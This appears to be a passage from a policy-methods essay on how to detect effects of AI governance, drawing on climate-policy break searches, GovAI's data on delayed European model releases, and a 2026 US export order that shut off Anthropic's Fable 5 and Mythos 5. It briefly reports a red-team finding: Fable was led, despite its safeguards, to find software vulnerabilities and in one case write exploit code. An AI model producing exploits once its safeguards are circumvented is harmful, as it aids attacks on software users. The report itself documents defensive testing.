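The group of developers the policy did not reach shrinks over time. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) had this problem when comparing AI users with non-users among software developers at one company. After the release of Claude Opus 4.6, only 36 developers had even one month without recorded AI use, so the estimates were imprecise. Twelve companies had published frameworks by the end of 2025, so a study of frontier developers would have far fewer than 36 left for comparison.

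Companies also choose when to adopt a framework. If a company published one shortly before releasing a much better model, the framework would appear to speed up progress, just as it could in a Granger test. Matching companies on their past releases would not solve this, because it would not account for what they know about their unreleased models.

A government order to one company avoids that kind of self-selection. The export directive of June 2026 was sudden and partly temporary, like the Italian ban, and it applied only to Anthropic. But OpenAI, the obvious comparison, was limiting its own GPT-5.6 models that month. Officials had also singled out Anthropic because of what its models could do.

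Researchers could also compare models trained with just over 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in SB 53, with models trained with just under that amount. This comparison is less reliable because developers can choose which side of the threshold they are on. A company planning a run of 1.1 × 10²⁶ operations could cut it to 0.9 × 10²⁶, and the group just below the threshold would then include the developers most eager to avoid the law.

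Outsiders may also not know which side of the threshold a model is on. If a compute estimate is four times too high, a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations appears to be above it. A company with models on both sides may also use the same safety procedures for all of them. The comparison would then show no effect, even if the law had changed those procedures.

### One worldwide frontier

The capability frontier is the best score that any model in the world has reached, so there is no second frontier to compare it with. An analyst also can't build a synthetic control for the leading developer from its rivals. Abadie's method uses a weighted average of the other units, so it requires the treated unit to lie within their range, and the leader by definition scores above them. If the leader scores 155 and its rivals score 150, 147 and 140, no set of weights gives more than 150.

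Abadie suggests using changes or growth rates when a unit is too extreme to match. This would make a match possible, because a rival can improve as fast as the leader even if its scores are lower. But rivals learn from the leader's published research, hire its staff and try to match its products. A rule that slowed the leader could therefore slow them too, and the comparison would understate the effect. The rule could also give rivals a chance to catch up, which would make the leader look slower by comparison even if the world's best score rose as fast as it would have without the rule.

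## Starting from the change and working back to its cause

All the designs so far begin with a policy and look for its effect. An analyst can also find a change in the outcome first and then look for its cause. Climate researchers do this by searching many series for sudden breaks without using any policy dates. For AI releases, researchers have examined late or missing models one at a time, using documents to find out what held each one up.

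### Searching for breaks in emissions

In *Climate policies that achieved major emission reductions*, Stechemesser, Koch and colleagues (2024) studied about 1,500 policies that 41 countries adopted or tightened between 1998 and 2022. With so many policies, every country counts as treated, so a conventional comparison would have almost no statistical power. They therefore looked first for large falls in carbon dioxide emissions, then for policies that could explain them.

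They searched four sectors separately: buildings, electricity, industry and transport. A regression predicts a country's normal emissions from its GDP, population, weather and trend, using other countries for comparison. It then adds a step variable for each country in each year:

log emissionsᵢₜ = normal levelᵢₜ + Σ γᵢₛ stepᵢₛₜ + error

The variable stepᵢₛₜ represents a possible change in country i from year s onwards. If a country's emissions fall by 20% in 2015 and similar countries' emissions don't, the 2015 step gets a coefficient of about −0.22, the natural logarithm of 0.8.

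Testing for steps is difficult because there are nearly as many possible steps as observations. *Bayesian Indicator-Saturated Regression* (Konrad, Vashold and Crespo Cuaresma, 2026) gives the number of possible steps as N(T − 3) for N countries and T years, so ten countries over 30 years have 270 possible steps and 300 observations. The usual software therefore tests the steps in blocks, drops the insignificant ones and tests the rest together.

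Stechemesser and colleagues found 69 large falls, averaging 19.4%. For each fall, they looked for policies that the country had adopted or tightened in that sector within two years before or after it. They found at least one policy for 63 of the falls, and two or more for about 70% of the falls.

Searching for breaks without using policy dates prevents researchers from choosing the date or lag that gives the best result. But the matching step restores much of that freedom, because it accepts any policy within two years on either side of a break, which makes a five-year window. Spread over 41 countries, four sectors and 25 years, 1,500 policies come to about 1.8 per window. If governments adopted them at random times, 84% of windows would contain at least one, and chance alone would match about 58 of the 69 breaks. The true figure is probably lower, because policies tend to come in bunches,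 but 63 matches are still much weaker evidence than they seem. Applying the same rule to randomly chosen years would show how many matches to expect by chance.

The evidence is better for individual breaks, where other research can support the match to a policy. British emissions from electricity had downward breaks in 2015 and 2016, after the government set a minimum carbon price for power producers in 2013. Earlier studies had credited that price with a large effect. But Britain also tightened air pollution standards, supported renewables and announced the end of coal power around the same time. Stechemesser and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether one policy in such a mix caused most of the effect.

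### Breaks that are false, misdated or too gradual to find

A search this large also finds false breaks. *Effective climate policies for major emission reductions of ozone precursors* (2025) applies a similar method to air pollutants, with target false-positive rates of 0.1% and 1%. A search of 41 countries, four sectors and 21 years has about 3,400 possible steps. A rate of 1% would produce about 34 false breaks, half of them falls, while 0.1% would produce about three.

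The list of breaks also depends on the software. Konrad and colleagues reanalysed an earlier study of road transport in 15 European countries, which had found ten falls in emissions. Their method confirmed most of the large ones and added several more, including one in Italy sometime between 2007 and 2010. They matched the Italian break to biofuel quotas, incentives to buy cleaner cars and a congestion charge in Milan, but those years also include the financial crisis. The model controls for GDP and for shocks common to all 15 countries, but the crisis could have affected Italian transport in other ways. A charge in one city also can't have done much to national emissions. They recognise the problem and don't make strong causal claims, because the method has to assume that no other major factor caused the break.

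They also show that the exact date of a moderate break is impossible to recover, because the steps for neighbouring years are almost identical. In their simulations, the standard software did well when four of ten countries had one break each, but much worse with 12 breaks in total, even when each break was more than three times the size of the typical noise.

Policies that work gradually cause no break. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to analysis of 1,500 climate policies*, Bob Ward of the London School of Economics objects that the study overlooks Britain's Climate Change Act of 2008, which created carbon budgets. Michael Grubb of University College London calls the study the most sophisticated to date but says it misses the cumulative effect of many smaller measures. The smallest fall the method could detect was between 4.5% and 13%. Company safety frameworks seem closer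 to the Climate Change Act than to a carbon price, since they create procedures whose effects may build up over years.

### What the method would need in AI

No published study appears to have started from a change in AI development and searched backward for a governance event that caused it. Such a search would need several things that climate researchers have and AI researchers mostly lack.

| Requirement | Climate policy | AI governance |
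|---|---|---|
| Many separate series | 41 countries in four sectors | One worldwide frontier and a few leading developers |
| A way to predict normal change | GDP, population and weather | No established equivalent |
| A consistent list of policies | About 1,500, sorted into 48 types by the OECD | Lists that differ in what they count as an event |
| Policies that differ between units | National taxes, bans and subsidies | Many rules that reach all leading developers at once |

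The number of series matters most, because a break in a single series can match several events. Epoch AI has in effect already searched one series, the worldwide frontier, for the date when capability growth changed, and found April 2024. Under the two-year matching rule, that break matches eight of the ten governance events in the earlier table, dated by adoption. Shortening the window to six months still leaves three: President Biden's executive order, the Seoul commitments and the EU AI Act. The series provides no evidence for favouring one of these over the others, or over the new training methods introduced at about the same time.

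Analyses of a single series have the same limits in other fields. *Introducing and Repealing an EV Subsidy* (2026) searches New Zealand's vehicle registrations for breaks around a subsidy for cleaner cars, and states that this analysis cannot identify causal effects by itself. It also requires at least ten months between breaks, so that each average is based on enough data. With AI data up to November 2026, that rule would exclude any break after February, including any that followed the US government's actions in June.

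An analyst could use one series per developer instead. If Anthropic's releases slowed while Google's and OpenAI's did not, the cause would probably be something particular to Anthropic. But it could as easily be a failed training run as a new safety framework, and searching back from the slowdown wouldn't show which. Comparing developers also removes whatever they have in common, including the effects of rules that affect them all equally.

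There may also be very few breaks to find. Stechemesser and colleagues found about one matched break for every 24 climate policies. At that rate, ten AI governance events would produce less than half a break on average, though AI policy could easily be more or less effective than climate policy.

### Why some models reached Europe late

With so few events, it makes sense to investigate each one individually, as GovAI's researchers did with delays in Europe. Of the 375 releases they studied, 11% (about 41) arrived late or not at all in the EU, and 7% (about 27) in the UK. These add up to the study's total of 68, so the study seems to count a model twice if it was late in both places.

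Using public sources, the researchers tentatively attributed 56 of the cases mainly to regulation, especially data protection law's limits on training with personal data. Models that handle images, audio or live video seemed to face more obstacles than text models. In nine cases the main reason appeared to be something else, such as a shortage of computing power, missing language support or an unfinished product. That leaves three cases in neither group.

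The rates differed widely between companies. About 26% of Meta's releases were late or missing in the EU and 15% in the UK, the highest rates of the four companies. The overall figures therefore depend partly on how many models Meta released and on its dealings with regulators.

The researchers found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed anything, but others have blamed it. In a survey of late AI products, the law firm Taylor Wessing (2024) linked Apple's delays to the EU's Digital Markets Act, Meta's to data protection law and OpenAI's to the AI Act. If the firm is right about OpenAI, the company was reacting to duties that did not yet apply to it, and a test based on enforcement dates would miss that kind of anticipation.

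### Can the companies' reasons be trusted?

In July 2024, Meta decided to withhold a new Llama model from the EU. According to the Irish Examiner's *Meta blames 'unpredictable' regulators*, the company's spokesperson cited "the unpredictable nature of the European regulatory environment". This could mean the AI Act, which was due to enter into force the following month, but the spokesperson's statement names no law. Regulators had also told Meta to stop training its models on European users' Facebook and Instagram posts. That order points to data protection as the reason, and it is evidence that doesn't depend on Meta's own explanation.

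Companies have a motive to blame regulators. CEPA, a think tank, reports that many European policymakers believe American technology firms delay products on purpose to undermine the new rules, while the firms insist they are being prudent. A company may also prefer citing an unclear law to admitting that it is short of chips or that its product isn't ready. If so, some of the 56 cases belong with the nine. But a company negotiating with a regulator might keep quiet about a legal problem, which would create the opposite bias.

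The main conclusion would hold despite a fair number of mistakes, because at least 23 of the 56 attributions would have to be wrong before regulation accounted for less than half of the 68 cases. That many errors seem unlikely if they are independent, but they may not be. One misleading statement about the European rules could affect the attribution of several models from the same company.

The difference between the EU and the UK offers a partial check that doesn't rely on company statements. Both have broadly the same data protection law. In *AI at Risk in the EU*, Arnal (2025) attributes the difference to how regulators apply that law, arguing that the UK quickly decided Meta could train its models while EU authorities reached conflicting interpretations. GovAI's researchers likewise point to stricter enforcement and slower clarification in the EU. The gap is consistent with regulation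 as the cause but doesn't prove it. Companies might also withhold more models from the EU to put pressure on Brussels, or because missing language support is less of a problem in the UK.

### Late access is not slower development

These delays provide little information about AI development. The longest delay for a leading model was for Claude 3 Opus, whose web app reached the EU 71 days after Anthropic released it in the United States. The model had the highest score on the Epoch Capabilities Index at its US release, so the capability record rose on that date. European software developers could also use the model through its API from the first day.

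News coverage has blurred the distinction between developing AI models and making them available. *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says* (Markeviciute, 2026) reports the GovAI figures accurately but describes the rules as "limiting AI development in Europe". The GovAI study measured when people in Europe could use models that companies had mostly built elsewhere.

Its design would also miss some real effects on development. Suppose a European rule made a company spend an extra month on testing and then release its model everywhere on the same day. The release would be a month later worldwide, but the gap between the European and American release dates would be zero. An order to stop training on certain data might also make a model worse without changing its release date.

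GovAI's researchers found no delays in the EU or the UK for models released publicly in the first five months of 2026, although companies limited several other models to selected organisations. They suggest that American national security concerns may now be a greater barrier to access than European regulation.

### The withdrawal of Fable and Mythos

On 12 June 2026, three days after releasing Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic switched both models off for everyone. They share the same underlying model, but Fable, which was open to the public, has stronger safeguards than Mythos, which was for selected cybersecurity partners. Documents establish the cause of the shutdown without any statistics.

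According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the order arrived at 5:21 pm in Washington. It barred access by any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including those employed by Anthropic. The company later explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had to cut off all users to comply because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time.

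A company's explanation is weak evidence when it is the only source, as it is in some of GovAI's cases. Here the government's side confirms it. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that an American official told Bloomberg the Commerce Department had sent the letter. Reuters and Bloomberg both saw copies. Anthropic and the government disagreed about whether the order was justified, but not about what it required.

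The later changes in the rule are even stronger evidence, because access followed each of them:

| Date in 2026 | Rule | Access |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | No export restriction | Fable 5 public, Mythos 5 for selected partners |
| 12 June | Licence required for any foreign national | Both models off for all users |
| 26 June | Exemption for listed organisations, Mythos 5 only | Mythos 5 restored to a set of American organisations |
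| 30 June | Restrictions withdrawn | Anthropic announces Fable 5's return |
| 1 July | No export restriction | Fable 5 available worldwide |

A technical failure could hardly explain why Mythos came back first, for organisations that the government had approved, while Fable stayed off, though it could explain why the two models disappeared on one evening. Anthropic's other models kept working throughout. Political scientists call this process tracing. The researcher checks whether each step that an explanation implies happened, and whether rival explanations would leave the same evidence.

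A Granger test on the usual series would miss the withdrawal, because Fable 5 counts as a June release whether or not customers could use it for the rest of the month, and its benchmark scores stay in the capability record.

OpenAI's decision to limit GPT-5.6 to trusted partners that month is a less certain case. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) quotes the developer, without naming it, as calling this a "short-term step" at the government's request. A request leaves a company more choice than an order with criminal penalties, and OpenAI might have begun with a limited preview anyway. The documents make it likely that the government influenced the release, but they don't establish how much this delayed public access.

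### Why did the government act?

The reasons for the order are harder to establish than its effect. According to Anthropic, the Amazon report that prompted the order showed a way to get Fable to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. In one case the model also wrote code to exploit a flaw. Anthropic says that every model it tested, including its much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. The company had an interest in making the problem look small, though it reports that government testers agreed its safeguards were very strong.

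Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic relied partly on a regulation about military intelligence users, according to Mayer Brown's legal analysis, so it named a type of risk but apparently not the evidence that Anthropic's models posed it. This helps to reconcile two news reports that seem to conflict. *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report in Dawn, describes a fear that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models. *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report in News Times, says Lutnick did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. Anthropic also complained that it received no specific details.

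Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes speculation that officials were targeting Anthropic, since it was unclear why they had singled out its models. Earlier in the year, Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the government had put the company on a national security blacklist. The government lifted the restrictions once Anthropic had trained a filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. This fits a genuine security concern fairly well, but it doesn't rule out hostility as an additional reason for acting so abruptly. The head of the Commerce Department's export control bureau told Congress in July that other agencies had not reviewed the decision (S&P Global, 2026), so there may also be fewer records than usual of how officials reached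 it.

The order could also have slowed development, as well as restricting access, because it covered Anthropic's foreign employees. Some of the company's researchers may have lost access to its newest models until 26 June, when the government exempted them for Mythos 5. Other staff had to work on the new filter. Anyone measuring the effect would need Anthropic's internal records to estimate what those people would otherwise have done in those weeks.
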